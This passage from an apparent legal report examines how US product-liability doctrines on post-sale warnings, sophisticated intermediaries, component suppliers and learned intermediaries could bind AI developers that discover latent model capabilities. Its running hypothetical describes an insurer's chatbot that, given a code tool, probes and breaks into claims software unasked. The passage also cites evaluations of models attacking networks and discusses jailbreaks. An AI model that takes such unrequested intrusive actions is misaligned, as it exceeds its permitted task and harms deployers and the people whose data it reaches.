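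The presumption also works better when a warning explains how to use the model safely. The insurer would plausibly follow the warning "Do not give this model a tool that runs code without human approval". But "This model sometimes looks for security flaws unasked" may describe a risk that the insurer can avoid only by giving up the model. ALFA International argues that it makes little sense to presume that people would obey this second kind of warning, because they routinely and knowingly accept the risks of alcohol and prescription drugs. This is a defence lawyer's argument, but it is fair, since many deployers would keep using the model after reading such a warning.

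### Why most deployers would have to rely on their contracts

The insurer's own losses would probably be financial. It might have to shut down the chatbot, rebuild it on another model, compensate customers and pay lawyers. The economic loss rule generally prevents a business from recovering purely financial losses under product liability law. Courts leave such losses to contract law, on the theory that a buyer and seller can decide in advance who bears them and set the price accordingly. States recognise various exceptions to the rule.

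Related rules make the same distinction. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) describes "tort based" warranty claims as claims for personal injury or for damage to property other than the product itself. If the model damaged the insurer's servers, the insurer might have a claim for property damage. Deleted claims records are a harder case because it is less clear that data counts as property for this purpose.

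Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should widen the duty of care in negligence to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. A chatbot that stole from policyholders might qualify. Because this is a proposed change, a deployer shouldn't count on it now.

The deployer is the one who can act on a warning, but if the developer fails to give one, an injured outsider usually has the better tort claim. A deployer seeking to recover its own financial losses usually has to rely on whatever notice its contract promises.

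### Section 10 of the Restatement

An ordinary failure-to-warn claim depends on what was known or knowable when the seller supplied the product. A developer that finds a capability six months after release can argue that nobody could have found it earlier. A post-sale duty to warn covers that situation. Its best-known statement is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1997 and published in 1998. Courts can adopt a Restatement's rules, but the Restatement is not itself law.

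Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would have warned. A reasonable person would do so if four conditions hold:

1. The product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property, and the seller knows this or reasonably should know it.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
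3. The seller can get a warning to those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The claimant has to establish all four. A terrible risk does not make up for a seller's inability to find anyone to warn.

According to the drafters' comments on section 10, reprinted in a footnote in the Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *DeSantis v. Frick Co* (1999), the duty can arise whether or not the product was defective when sold. This matters for AI because a capability is not obviously a defect. A security team may buy a model because it finds flaws in software, but the same skill is a hazard in a claims chatbot. Under section 10, the claimant can argue that the skill creates a substantial risk without first showing that it is a defect.

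If a product was defective when sold, a later warning generally does not relieve the seller of liability. A developer that released a model after careless testing could still be liable for the original defect even if it sent an excellent notice six months later.

Under the comments, a seller usually doesn't have to monitor products in the field constantly, because that would be too burdensome, so most post-sale duties begin when someone brings the seller new information. But a seller with reasonable grounds to suspect an unknown risk may have to investigate, especially if the risk is great. Courts have traditionally required makers of prescription drugs and devices to keep testing and monitoring them after sale.

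Most manufacturers are excused from monitoring their products after sale because of the cost, but that reason is weaker for some AI developers. A toaster company would have to visit kitchens to see how people use its toasters. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can often examine the traffic, subject to its privacy terms, and can test the same model again at any time. This supports treating such a developer more like a drug company. The analogy is much less persuasive when the model runs on a cloud service that withholds customers' prompts from the developer, as Amazon's normally does.

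The fourth condition is the ordinary negligence test applied to a warning. Lawyers often express that test with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is required if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a notice to 18,000 deployers would take $100,000 of staff time and would lower the chance of a $20 million loss by two percentage points. Then *P* × *L* is $400,000, and the developer should send it. Courts rarely have figures like these, but the formula shows why a cheap warning can be required even when disaster is unlikely.

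James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the two professors who led the drafting, knew how much the duty asked of sellers. In an article quoted in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003), they called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". A seller might have to think about a product decades after it stopped making it. The four conditions are largely meant to keep the duty from becoming that broad.

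### The motor maker that could not find the homeowners

The Minnesota Supreme Court's decision in *Great Northern Insurance Company v. Honeywell International, Inc.* (2018) is especially useful for AI because it concerns a company far up a supply chain. McMillan Electric made motors for a Canadian company, Nutech, which built them into home ventilators. Nutech sold about 48,000 of the ventilators in Canada, and Honeywell distributed about 18,000 under its own name in the United States. Two of them went into a new house in Eden Prairie, Minnesota, in 1996.

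Sometime after 2003 Nutech told McMillan that ventilators were catching fire. In 2006 it told McMillan about a voluntary inspection programme. Nutech's investigators thought that a motor with too much oil in it might ignite when it failed, but nobody was sure of the cause. In June 2010 Nutech recalled the ventilators in Canada but not in the United States. McMillan took no part and would not let Nutech use its name in the recall.

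The house in Eden Prairie caught fire in May 2012. By then, about ten other ventilators with McMillan motors had caught fire. No one was hurt, but the damage was substantial. Great Northern, the homeowners' insurer, paid for it and then sued in their place. It could sue in tort even though its own loss was financial, because it had taken over the homeowners' claim for the damage to their house.

The court adopted section 10 and applied its four conditions. McMillan knew about a substantial risk, and the risk was great enough to justify a warning. But McMillan sold only to Nutech and had no records of where the ventilators went or who used them, so it could not identify or reach the homeowners. McMillan also knew that Nutech was aware of the fires and was warning people, at least in Canada. Because two of the conditions were not met, McMillan owed the homeowners no post-sale warning.

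McMillan still faced claims of negligence, product liability and breach of warranty, which the court sent back for further proceedings. By contrast, the trial judge had found an open question about whether Nutech and Honeywell, also in the chain, owed a post-sale warning, and both settled. Under section 10, one company's silence can be reasonable while another's is not, because each knows different things and can reach different people.

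Minnesota law had previously relied on a 1988 case about Goodyear truck-tyre rims that sometimes exploded. Federal judges had drawn five factors from that case, including whether the seller had already chosen to warn. The court dropped that factor, partly because it might discourage companies from warning.

### A golf car and a freezer

*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), decided by the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, shows that section 10 works differently when the seller knows who has the product. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in July 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. The manufacturer, Textron, had sold the car in 2001 to an authorised dealer, which leased it to the track for the race weekend. The only warning about riding on the back was on the dashboard, where a person on the back would not see it.

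Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a fall from another Textron golf car wrote to ask the company to put a warning on the back. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the information on within the company. Textron also knew that the dealer owned the car, because the dealer asked it for new stickers when the old ones wore out. In 2008 Textron began putting warnings on the back.

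New Hampshire's highest court had never ruled on a post-sale duty. The federal judge predicted that it would recognise one under section 10 and let the claim go to trial, without deciding whether Textron was liable. Textron argued that people at the track already knew the danger. The judge answered that the condition concerns what a reasonable seller would assume its customers know, not what the victim actually knew, and that Textron's dashboard sticker suggested the company thought people needed a warning.

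In *DeSantis*, the Superior Court of Pennsylvania refused to adopt section 10. Frick had sold an industrial freezer in 1964. In 1993 a valve ruptured, and Angela DeSantis, who worked at the plant, died from inhaling ammonia. By then the industry had devices that reduced the danger, and Frick had not told the freezer's owner about them. The court gave two reasons for its decision. Pennsylvania law required a defect at the time of sale, which section 10 does not require. Liability under section 10 also depends on what a reasonable seller would do, which the state's courts regarded as a negligence question that did not belong in strict liability.

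The court added that the claim would have failed under section 10 anyway, because the plant had changed hands and a fire in 1988 had destroyed most of Frick's customer records. One judge dissented and would have sent the case to trial, because the risk and the remedies were well known in the industry and Frick had said nothing.

Pennsylvania does recognise a duty to warn after sale when the defect existed at the time of sale. In an earlier case, a helicopter manufacturer received a notice about a faulty oil pump in an engine that another company had supplied. It did not forward the notice to the helicopter's owner, and two people died in a crash. The state's supreme court held that the manufacturer should have warned the owner. The AI equivalent would be a company that receives a developer's notice about a model and does not pass it on.

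### How the states divide

The table follows ALFA International's count. Virginia appears in two rows and Maine in none, although ALFA International notes elsewhere that Maine recognises a duty but rejects the Restatement's version.

| Position on a post-sale duty to warn | Number of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted section 10 | 4 | Alaska, Iowa, Massachusetts, Minnesota |
| Duty not expressly limited to hidden defects | 12 | New Jersey, New York, Ohio |
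| Duty only for hidden defects | 9 | Arizona, Michigan, Pennsylvania |
| Duty predicted by a federal court | 3 | New Hampshire, Utah, Virginia |
| Split or uncertain | 3 | Kentucky, Nevada, Virginia |
| No duty, or no case supporting one | 19 | California, Florida, Texas (with exceptions) |

These categories are rough. ALFA International lists California as having no duty, yet the Judicial Council of California quotes a 1999 decision that a manufacturer's duty to warn lasts as long as the product is in use. That decision was about a medical product, which may explain the difference. ALFA International puts Illinois among the states with a limited duty, but Bexis (2024), on a blog about drug and device law, says Illinois rejects the duty. Both cite the same 2011 case against Ford.

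A nationwide developer can't pick the state whose law suits it best, because deployers and injured outsiders may be anywhere. It therefore makes sense for the developer to plan for the states that recognise a post-sale duty to warn.

The law in the nine states in the third row raises a problem particular to AI. A latent capability was in the model at release, so it resembles the faulty oil pump more than the freezer's missing safety device. But if a court in one of those states decides that a capability is not a defect, the claim might fail. A claimant would do better to argue that the defect was the lack of a warning or safeguard than that it was the capability itself.

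### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model sold directly to deployers fits section 10 well. The developer has its customers' email addresses and billing details, so it can often reach all of them within a day at little cost. The insurer can respond by removing a tool or narrowing the chatbot's permissions. If the finding is new and unpublished, the developer can safely assume that customers don't know about it. The remaining question is whether the risk is substantial.

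The developer's position is similar to that of a helicopter manufacturer in Pennsylvania. *Federal District Court Recognizes Important Limitations on “Post-Sale Duty to Warn”* (Salvati, 2023) describes how a federal court refused to extend the state's post-sale duty to warn to a snow thrower that the claimant had allegedly bought from an anonymous seller at a flea market. Helicopters, by contrast, sell in a small market and come back for servicing, which gives the manufacturer a natural opportunity to warn. A hosted model has thousands of buyers, but each one contacts the service whenever it uses the model.

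A warning about a latent capability may not count as "after sale", because the developer supplies the model again each time it answers a request. A claimant could argue that a developer which keeps selling access after finding a danger breaches the ordinary duty to warn, so no special post-sale rule is needed. This is certainly true for customers who sign up after the discovery, and the argument would help claimants in states that recognise no post-sale duty.

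When the insurer buys through a cloud host, the developer may know only the host, much as McMillan knew only Nutech. But Nutech already knew about the fires and had told McMillan about them, whereas a host may learn of a capability only if the developer tells it. The developer can easily identify and contact the host, so *Great Northern* does not excuse a failure to warn it. *Webb* addresses when a supplier may rely on such a buyer to pass a warning on. Under the comments to section 10, a host that knows of the capability would be like a retailer that has learned of a danger, and its duty to warn its own customers would depend on whether a reasonable host would do so.

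An open-weight model resembles the second-hand snow blower in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001), because its developer may not be able to identify the people using it. In that case, before the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a man had lost four fingers to a snow blower he bought at a flea market in 1982. Ariens had made it in 1966, and studies in the early 1970s had described the danger. The court adopted section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability but found that Ariens owed him no warning. The court said he belonged to a "universe too diffuse and too large" for a manufacturer to identify. A warning in the 1970s would not have reached him, because he didn't yet own the machine.

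Someone who runs a modified copy of an open-weight model obtained from a stranger is in a similar position, because the developer has no list of such people and no way to make one. But the comparison with snow blowers understates how easily developers can warn users. Everyone who downloads the model from the developer's own page sees that page, so a notice there can reach new users for years. Many deployers of open-weight models are also businesses that read security bulletins, which few owners of old snow blowers do.

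Under the comments to section 10, a seller does not need names and addresses if it can identify a class of users, and when it can't contact people directly it may have to use the public media. The lower appeals court in the Ariens case suggested that a sufficiently urgent danger to a large number of people might require a warning over the internet. A developer can now post a notice on a model's download page in an afternoon, though an internet warning may have sounded like a major undertaking in 2000.

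The cost formula supports the same conclusion. Suppose a public notice reaches only one in twenty of the deployers who need it. In the earlier example, the reduction in risk falls from two percentage points to a tenth of a point, and the expected benefit falls from $400,000 to $20,000. That is still more than the few thousand dollars of staff time needed to produce the notice. A claimant would have most difficulty with the requirement that the seller can communicate "effectively", since a court might decide that reaching one deployer in twenty isn't effective. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has a good defence against a claim that it should have tracked down every copy, but a much weaker one if it published nothing.

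### When a suspicion is enough

Section 10 covers what the seller "reasonably should know" as well as what it knows, but not what it could only guess. The Judicial Council of California quotes a rule that drug manufacturers need not warn of risks that are "merely speculative or conjectural". In a 2014 Massachusetts case about a child's shoe caught in an escalator, a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the evidence of danger was only conjecture.

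Yet the duty does not require certainty either. McMillan accepted that it knew of a risk even though nobody had established why the ventilators were catching fire. About ten fires among tens of thousands of ventilators were enough, and an unproven theory about oil did not change that. Likewise, a developer should not be able to wait until it understands why a model can do something before telling deployers that the model has done it.

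When a risk is more than a guess but not yet known, the comments to section 10 sensibly suggest investigating. If a closely related model proves able to break into claims software, the developer has a specific reason to test the deployed model. If it chooses not to, a court could treat it as knowing what a reasonable test would have shown. According to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, knowledge acquired after the sale can trigger the duty in New Jersey whether it is actual or "constructive", meaning that the law attributes it to a seller who should have had it.

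The fact that tests miss things is too general to require a warning. The AI Security Institute's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into the Zero Energy network with more time or tokens is also weak evidence by itself, because the model failed every time, but it would be a good reason to run the test again. One success followed by ten failures is stronger evidence, because an attacker may be able to try hundreds of times. If one person's report is credible and the possible harm is severe, the developer probably has to investigate quickly.

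It may also matter who in the company has the information. Textron's lawyer received the letter about the earlier death, but the people who designed the warnings apparently did not. A developer can make the same mistake if an outside researcher's report never gets past a support inbox. The majority in *DeSantis* saw no evidence that Frick was aware of any risk in its system, but the dissenting judge pointed out that Frick belonged to a trade association that had published material on the danger in 1989 and 1990. Under the dissent's approach, which is closer to California's expert standard, a developer would have trouble claiming it didn't know about a published paper on its own model.

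### Harm that depends on someone else's misuse

Most of the worrying capabilities, such as hacking, hurt people only if someone misuses them. US product law does not generally draw a clean line between the risk from a product and the risk from the person misusing it, so a developer may struggle to argue that the criminal, and not the model, poses the substantial risk. California's jury instructions on both strict liability and negligence cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, and under one of the decisions they quote, manufacturers should foresee some abuse by third parties as well as by users. Misuse is a complete defence only if nobody could have foreseen it and it was the sole cause of the injury.

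Few misuses are more foreseeable than people trying to hack with a model that is good at hacking. A developer would struggle to deny this if it had restricted access to the model for that reason or published tests of how well the model refuses such requests. The risk must also be substantial, however. Under the comments to section 10, no duty arises over accidents that are both infrequent and unlikely to cause substantial harm. A duty could therefore arise over a capability that lets a novice empty a claims database, even if few customers ever tried it, but not over one that saves an expert an hour on a minor prank.

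Jailbreaks complicate the duty to warn. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will argue that a user who jailbreaks a model breaks the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm. The article would limit that defence to sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a developer could install weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them. The same distinction seems right for a duty to warn. The insurer needs to know if an ordinary customer can reach the capability by rewording a request twice. If reaching it takes a specialist six months, the case for a warning depends much more on how serious the harm would be.

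Developers have a better argument when someone has modified the model. Chambers lists material alteration as a common defence, available when someone has changed the product and the change caused the injury. A person who fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its refusals has plainly changed it. But California's misuse rule depends on whether the alteration was foreseeable, and the developer of an open-weight model has invited people to alter it.

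A developer may also blame a scaffold that another company built. California does not require a seller to warn about dangers that arise entirely from someone else's product, even when the seller can foresee that people will use the two products together. This rule does not protect a seller whose own product contributes substantially to the harm. A scaffold can't break into a network without a model, so the developer would have difficulty showing that the danger arose entirely from the scaffold.

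Deployers are not always the right people to warn about misuse. An insurer can prevent customers from turning its chatbot against its own database, but changing the chatbot's permissions will not stop a criminal who buys separate access to the same model and attacks the insurer from outside. The company that makes the claims software could repair the flaw used in that attack. The comments to section 10 do not require the recipient of a warning to be a customer of the seller, only to be able to reduce the risk, so the software company may be the first party the developer should warn about such a capability.

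## Whether telling the deployer is enough

A developer that finds a latent capability can often tell its deployers, but it usually has no way to tell the insurer's policyholders, let alone the witness whose address is in the claims database. Suppliers of chemicals, machine parts and drugs have the same problem, because a business or a professional stands between them and the people at risk. US courts have several rules on when such a supplier can warn only its own buyer.

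### The asbestos broker and the pipe maker

In the 1970s Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the largest US maker of asbestos products. Special Electric earned a commission but never handled the asbestos, which went straight from a South African mine to Johns-Manville's plants. Johns-Manville's plant in Long Beach, California, made cement pipe. The recipe for the pipe did not call for crocidolite, but the plant recycled broken products, so traces ended up in the pipe. William Webb handled the pipe as a warehouseman and driver between 1969 and 1979. The pipe left a dusty residue and had no warning label. In 2011 doctors found that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer.

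A jury assigned 49 per cent of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18 per cent to Special Electric and 33 per cent to others. The trial judge then ruled for Special Electric, which had argued that it had no duty to warn a buyer that knew so much about asbestos. The Supreme Court of California held in 2016 that the judge was wrong to override the jury. It adopted a rule for sophisticated intermediaries under which a supplier meets its duty to end users if two things are true:

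1. It gave its buyer an adequate warning, or it knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product later.

The supplier has to prove both, and Special Electric had not. The evidence conflicted on whether it had consistently warned Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was hazardous, but nothing showed that it knew how much more hazardous crocidolite was, and at least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer. No evidence showed that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anybody. A former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had not warned even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

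The court took three factors from the Restatement for deciding whether reliance is reasonable. The first is the degree of risk, or how serious and how likely the harm is. A supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to ask how its buyer warns people. The second is how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, which depends on the buyer's knowledge, reputation for care and incentives. A manufacturer may, for example, keep quiet about an ingredient that would put customers off. The supplier can normally expect a buyer to meet its own legal duty to warn, but it can't ignore signs that the buyer won't. The third is whether the supplier could feasibly warn users itself. A company that delivers chemicals by tank truck has no package to label and probably doesn't know who the final users are.

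### What an expert deployer can be expected to know

California has a related rule for sophisticated users. In a 2008 case, a certified air-conditioning technician heated a pipe containing refrigerant, and the gas this released injured him. The court held that the equipment's manufacturer did not have to warn him, because technicians generally knew of the danger. The rule depends on what people in the trade generally know, so a technician who had forgotten his training would also lose.

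A security firm that buys a model to look for flaws in software is in much the same position as the technician. After the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy results, it could hardly complain that it wasn't told leading models can break into networks. The insurer, an expert in claims and fraud, may know in a general way that AI models can hack, as Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous. But it doesn't know that its own model, given a tool for running code, starts probing the claims software when a lookup fails. If this has shown up only in the developer's tests, even the security firm doesn't know it. Because the rule concerns the *specific* danger, a deployer's expertise should not replace notice of a newly discovered capability.

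The question is harder if the developer has published the finding but not sent it to the deployer. A large bank with its own AI testing team arguably should have read it, and under *Webb* that might be enough to excuse the developer from warning the bank. Two of the seven justices, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye and Justice Chin, agreed that the jury's verdict should stand but objected to this part of the rule. They argued that a supplier that gives no warning should escape liability only if it knows that its buyer is *actually* aware of the danger. Warning a direct buyer takes little more than a line in the sales contract or on the packaging. If a supplier may assume that its buyer knows, each buyer in the chain may assume the same about the next.

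The dissent's rule is the better one to apply to AI developers. They can easily email their direct customers, and they have little idea which customers have read the latest test results. A deployer that already knows about a capability loses only the minute it takes to read the email, so the majority's rule gains little by avoiding some pointless warnings.

### Relying on the deployer to fix the problem

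Notifying the insurer satisfies only the first half of the *Webb* test. The developer must also be able to rely on the insurer to warn its policyholders, and the insurer has a reason not to, because some would leave if they learned that its chatbot could break into their files.

But an earlier California case about ski bindings suggests that this may not matter much. The manufacturer knew that its bindings did not work properly with certain untreated plastic boots. It told a rental shop how to recognise and treat those boots, but did not warn individual skiers. When a skier's bindings failed to release in a fall, the court held that the manufacturer had done enough, because it had no effective way to reach skiers and the shop could deal with the boots before anyone rented them.

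The insurer is like the rental shop because it can remove the code tool before any customer misuses it. A warned policyholder could do little except stop using the chatbot, and the witness, who has never used it, could not even do that. For this kind of capability, the developer mainly needs to know whether the insurer will fix the problem, and secondarily whether it will tell its customers.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to check whether a deployer has acted on its warning, whereas an asbestos broker could not see inside its buyer's factory. If its privacy terms allow, the developer might see that the insurer is still attaching the code tool three weeks after the notice. It would then be hard for the developer to claim that it reasonably relied on the insurer. It should at least send a second notice to someone more senior, and it could block that use of the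 tool if the risk is serious enough.

Warning end users directly is more feasible for AI than for bulk chemicals, at least in principle. The dissent in *Webb* pointed out that advances in information technology may let even suppliers of raw materials identify and reach the people exposed. A developer could have a hosted model print a warning in every conversation, but nearly everyone who saw it would be using a product without the dangerous tool.

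### A model as a component

Under Section 5 of the Restatement, a component supplier is liable for injuries caused by a finished product only if the component was itself defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. The bulk supplier rule applies the same idea to raw materials such as sand and kerosene. Without these rules, suppliers would have to become experts on many end products and investigate factories they do not control.

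In a 1998 case about silicone breast implants, a California court held that a raw material supplier owes no duty to the final consumer if the material is not inherently dangerous, the buyer is sophisticated, the material changes substantially during manufacture, and the supplier has a limited role in creating the final product. The silicone supplier therefore did not have to warn patients, even though it knew its silicone was going into implants.

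The reason for the rule applies strongly to general models, which go into far more kinds of product than silicone does. If the insurer's chatbot misreads the exclusions in flood policies, the insurer is the one that chose the model for that job and was able to test it. Under the comments to section 5, a component seller has no duty to warn a sophisticated buyer that the part is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose.

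The rule doesn't cover dangers in the component itself. The Supreme Court of California limited the bulk supplier defence to materials that are not inherently dangerous, and it regards any dangerous product as defective if it lacks an adequate warning. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the most capable general models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities, whatever their intended use. If so, a model that can break into networks is more like an inherently dangerous material, such as asbestos, than an ordinary one, such as sand.

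A developer could reply that asbestos harms people who breathe it in, while a model does harm only if someone gives it a tool and then misuses it or leaves it unsupervised. This reply is fair if the capability appears only in one unusual scaffold that a single deployer has built. It is much weaker if the capability appears whenever someone attaches an ordinary code tool, because the same danger will then arise in hundreds of unrelated products built on the same model.

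*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies the law on component suppliers to AI. It recommends that courts consider, among other factors, each company's expertise, the context in which the system runs, the risks a supplier should foresee, and the stage at which safety measures are most efficient. Under these factors, which company is responsible depends on the risk. The insurer should answer for how well the chatbot handles claims because it knows the context, while the developer should disclose what the model can do because it has the expertise and the test results.

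A developer can also lose the protection of section 5 by helping to build the product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), a mother sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Google argued that it could not be liable because it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court let the claim against Google proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that, under the court's reasoning, Google could be liable as the manufacturer of a component part if, as alleged, it had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. The court had to assume at that stage that the mother's allegations were true, so it did not find that Google had done this. Still, a developer whose engineers help the insurer connect its chatbot to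 the claims database should expect to owe the insurer more than a developer that only sells access to the model. The developer that helps also knows which tools the chatbot has, so it can send a much more specific warning.

### Pumps that needed asbestos

Developers cannot foresee every product, but they know that many deployers will give their models tools. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a supplier has to say about something its buyer will add later. Five companies had made pumps, turbines and other equipment for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts, which the Navy often added after delivery. Two veterans who had served on the ships developed cancer. The companies that made the asbestos products had gone bankrupt, so the veterans and their wives sued the equipment manufacturers.

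Some courts had held manufacturers liable whenever they could foresee the dangerous addition. Others had accepted the "bare-metal defense", under which a manufacturer is never liable for parts that it did not make, sell or install. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court chose a rule between the two. A manufacturer has a duty to warn when

1. its product requires the addition of a part,
2. it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses, and
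3. it has no reason to believe that users will realise this.

A product "requires" a part if the manufacturer directs buyers to add it, if the product is useless without it, or if the manufacturer installs a part that buyers will have to replace with a similar one. The Court limited the rule to maritime law, where courts have traditionally shown special concern for sailors.

Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that each manufacturer understands its own product best and should be the only one responsible for warning about it, because sharing the duty weakens everyone's incentive to warn. Someone who buys a butcher's knife may expect a warning about knives but not about undercooked meat. He also thought the rule would be hard to apply, for example when a safer but more expensive substitute for the part exists.

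Tennessee declined to follow *DeVries* two years later. Donald Coffman, a mechanic at a chemical plant, had worked on valves, pumps and steam traps to which the plant had added asbestos. In *Coffman v. Armstrong International, Inc.*, Page (2021) wrote for the majority that the equipment manufacturers had no duty to warn him. A state statute makes a manufacturer liable only if its product was defective or unreasonably dangerous when it left the manufacturer's control, and the plant added the asbestos after that.

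Lee (2021), dissenting in *Coffman*, answered that a manufacturer that knows its product will need a dangerous part has already failed to warn when it ships the product. The statute also excuses manufacturers when an "unforeseeable" alteration makes a product dangerous, and Lee thought this word would be pointless if manufacturers were never liable for foreseeable alterations. Venkateswaran (2023), in a law review note, also argues that the court should have rejected the defence, because a warning label costs a manufacturer very little compared with what mesothelioma victims suffer.

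Under *DeVries*, a developer has arguably directed deployers to add tools if it sells a model for agent work and publishes instructions for connecting the model to them. A developer that sells a model only for conversation has a better defence, since the model is useful without tools.

But a model that knows how to attack software is more like the asbestos than the pump. Connecting it to an insurer's otherwise harmless code tool makes the tool dangerous, just as the asbestos the Navy added made the pumps dangerous. Gorsuch wrote that everyone agreed that asbestos suppliers had to warn, so even under the dissent's narrower rule, the developer would have to warn about the model's skill at hacking. It could leave warnings about flaws in the claims software to the company that makes that software.

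*Coffman* may also help developers less than it seems to, because the equipment contained no asbestos when it left the manufacturers, while a latent capability is in the model from the day of release. Developers of open-weight models could still argue that the Tennessee statute judges a product as it was when it left their control, so nothing they learned later can create a duty. This argument is harder to make for a hosted model, which in the ordinary sense never leaves the control of the developer or its cloud host.

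### Why the insurer is not like a doctor

The learned intermediary rule is more lenient, requiring manufacturers of prescription drugs and many medical devices to warn the doctor but not the patient. Groban (2024), in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, explains that if the manufacturer warns the doctor properly and the doctor doesn't tell the patient, the patient can sue only the doctor. Arnold & Porter's *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2014) traces the term to a 1966 federal appeals decision. Reed Smith, a law firm that favours the rule, reports in *The Learned Intermediary Rule* that it has support in all 50 states, including from the highest court or a statute in 37 of them.

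The rule depends on what doctors do. They are trained to understand technical warnings, they weigh each warning against a particular patient's needs, and law and medical ethics require them to tell the patient what matters. Without a doctor's help, a patient might misjudge the manufacturer's warning and refuse a treatment she needs.

Most of the exceptions cover situations where the doctor plays a smaller role. Some courts require manufacturers to warn people directly about vaccines given in mass immunisation programmes, and a few do the same for contraceptives. *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2007), a law review article that defends the rule, notes that only some states recognise these exceptions and that an exception for drugs advertised directly to consumers came from a single case.

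A drug manufacturer's responsibility to warn ends when it has warned the doctor, but a developer should not assume that its own ends when it has warned the deployer. An insurer that deploys a chatbot does not decide whether it is suitable for each policyholder, has no professional training in AI models, and has no equivalent of a doctor's duty to obtain informed consent. It is more like a mass vaccination clinic than a family doctor. A hospital where doctors review a model's advice before acting on it is closer to the family doctor, but its doctors are trained in medicine, so they too depend on the developer to tell them what the model can do.

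*Himes* could also help an injured customer prove causation. Michelle Himes said that electroconvulsive therapy had damaged her brain and memory, and that the device's manufacturer had not warned her doctor of this risk. The doctor would have recommended the treatment even with a warning. The court held that a patient can still win if she shows that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite the doctor's recommendation. If a court extended this reasoning to AI, a policyholder might win even though the insurer would have kept its chatbot unchanged after a warning. The policyholder would have to show that the insurer would have told customers about the risk and that a prudent customer would then have phoned instead of using the chatbot. This argument would not help the witness, who never chose to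 use the chatbot.

### When a cloud host stands in between

If the insurer gets its model through a cloud host, the developer's immediate buyer is the host. The host is technically expert, but it may not know about the danger, unlike the motor maker's buyer in *Great Northern*, so the developer has to warn the host.

It is less certain that the developer can leave the rest to the host. The host has account details for all its customers and can tell which of them use the model, which the developer may be unable to do. But the host sells many developers' models, may treat the notice as a routine bulletin, and has a commercial reason not to alarm its customers. The chain of assumptions that worried the *Webb* dissent is a realistic risk here, since the developer could assume that the host will inform deployers while the host assumes that they read the developer's website.

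A developer can solve much of this problem with a contract that requires the host to forward safety notices within a fixed number of days and to confirm that it has done so. The confirmation would be evidence of actual reliance, evidence that Special Electric could not produce. A developer that sends the host one email and never hears back has a much weaker case. Developers should also publish at least a short notice on their own websites, so that deployers can find out about the problem even if the host does nothing.

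### Who else needs a notice

Notifying the deployer should be enough when the danger arises inside the deployer's own product, the deployer can remove it, and the developer has good reason to believe that the deployer received the notice and will act on it. The insurer's code tool is an example. Warning every policyholder as well would do little good and might teach people to ignore warnings, a problem that concerned both sides in *DeVries*.

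End users need a warning when they can take precautions themselves. Suppose a developer discovers that the model it supplies to an insurer is unusually good at getting people to reveal their passwords in long conversations. The insurer can add a filter, but a policyholder who knows about the problem can protect herself even if the filter fails. The insurer is usually the right one to warn her, because it has her contact details and she knows who it is. The developer can make this more likely by supplying a short warning for customers and asking the insurer to confirm that it has sent the warning. If the risk is serious and the insurer refuses, the developer should warn users itself through whatever channel it has.

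A public notice is necessary when the developer can't identify the deployers, as with an open-weight model, or when no deployer can remove the danger, as when a criminal with separate access to the model attacks the insurer from outside. The notice may also inform attackers. To limit this risk, the developer can first give the technical details to those who can repair the flaws, such as the maker of the claims software, and tell everyone else only that the capability exists and which model versions have it.

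## How drug labels change when new risks are found

Prescription drugs have some of the most detailed rules in US law on what a supplier must do when it learns about a new risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each new drug and the exact wording of its label after the manufacturer has tested the drug on patients. Many more people then take it, often for longer and alongside other medicines, and some risks appear only then. The rules cover how quickly the manufacturer must report such a risk, how much evidence a new warning needs, and where on the label the warning goes. AI developers face similar decisions when they learn something new about a released model, but they have no comparable set of rules.

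The US Supreme Court explained in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019) that a drug's "label" includes, besides the sticker on the bottle, the often lengthy written material that goes to the prescribing doctor and comes with the bottle.

### From an injury to a report

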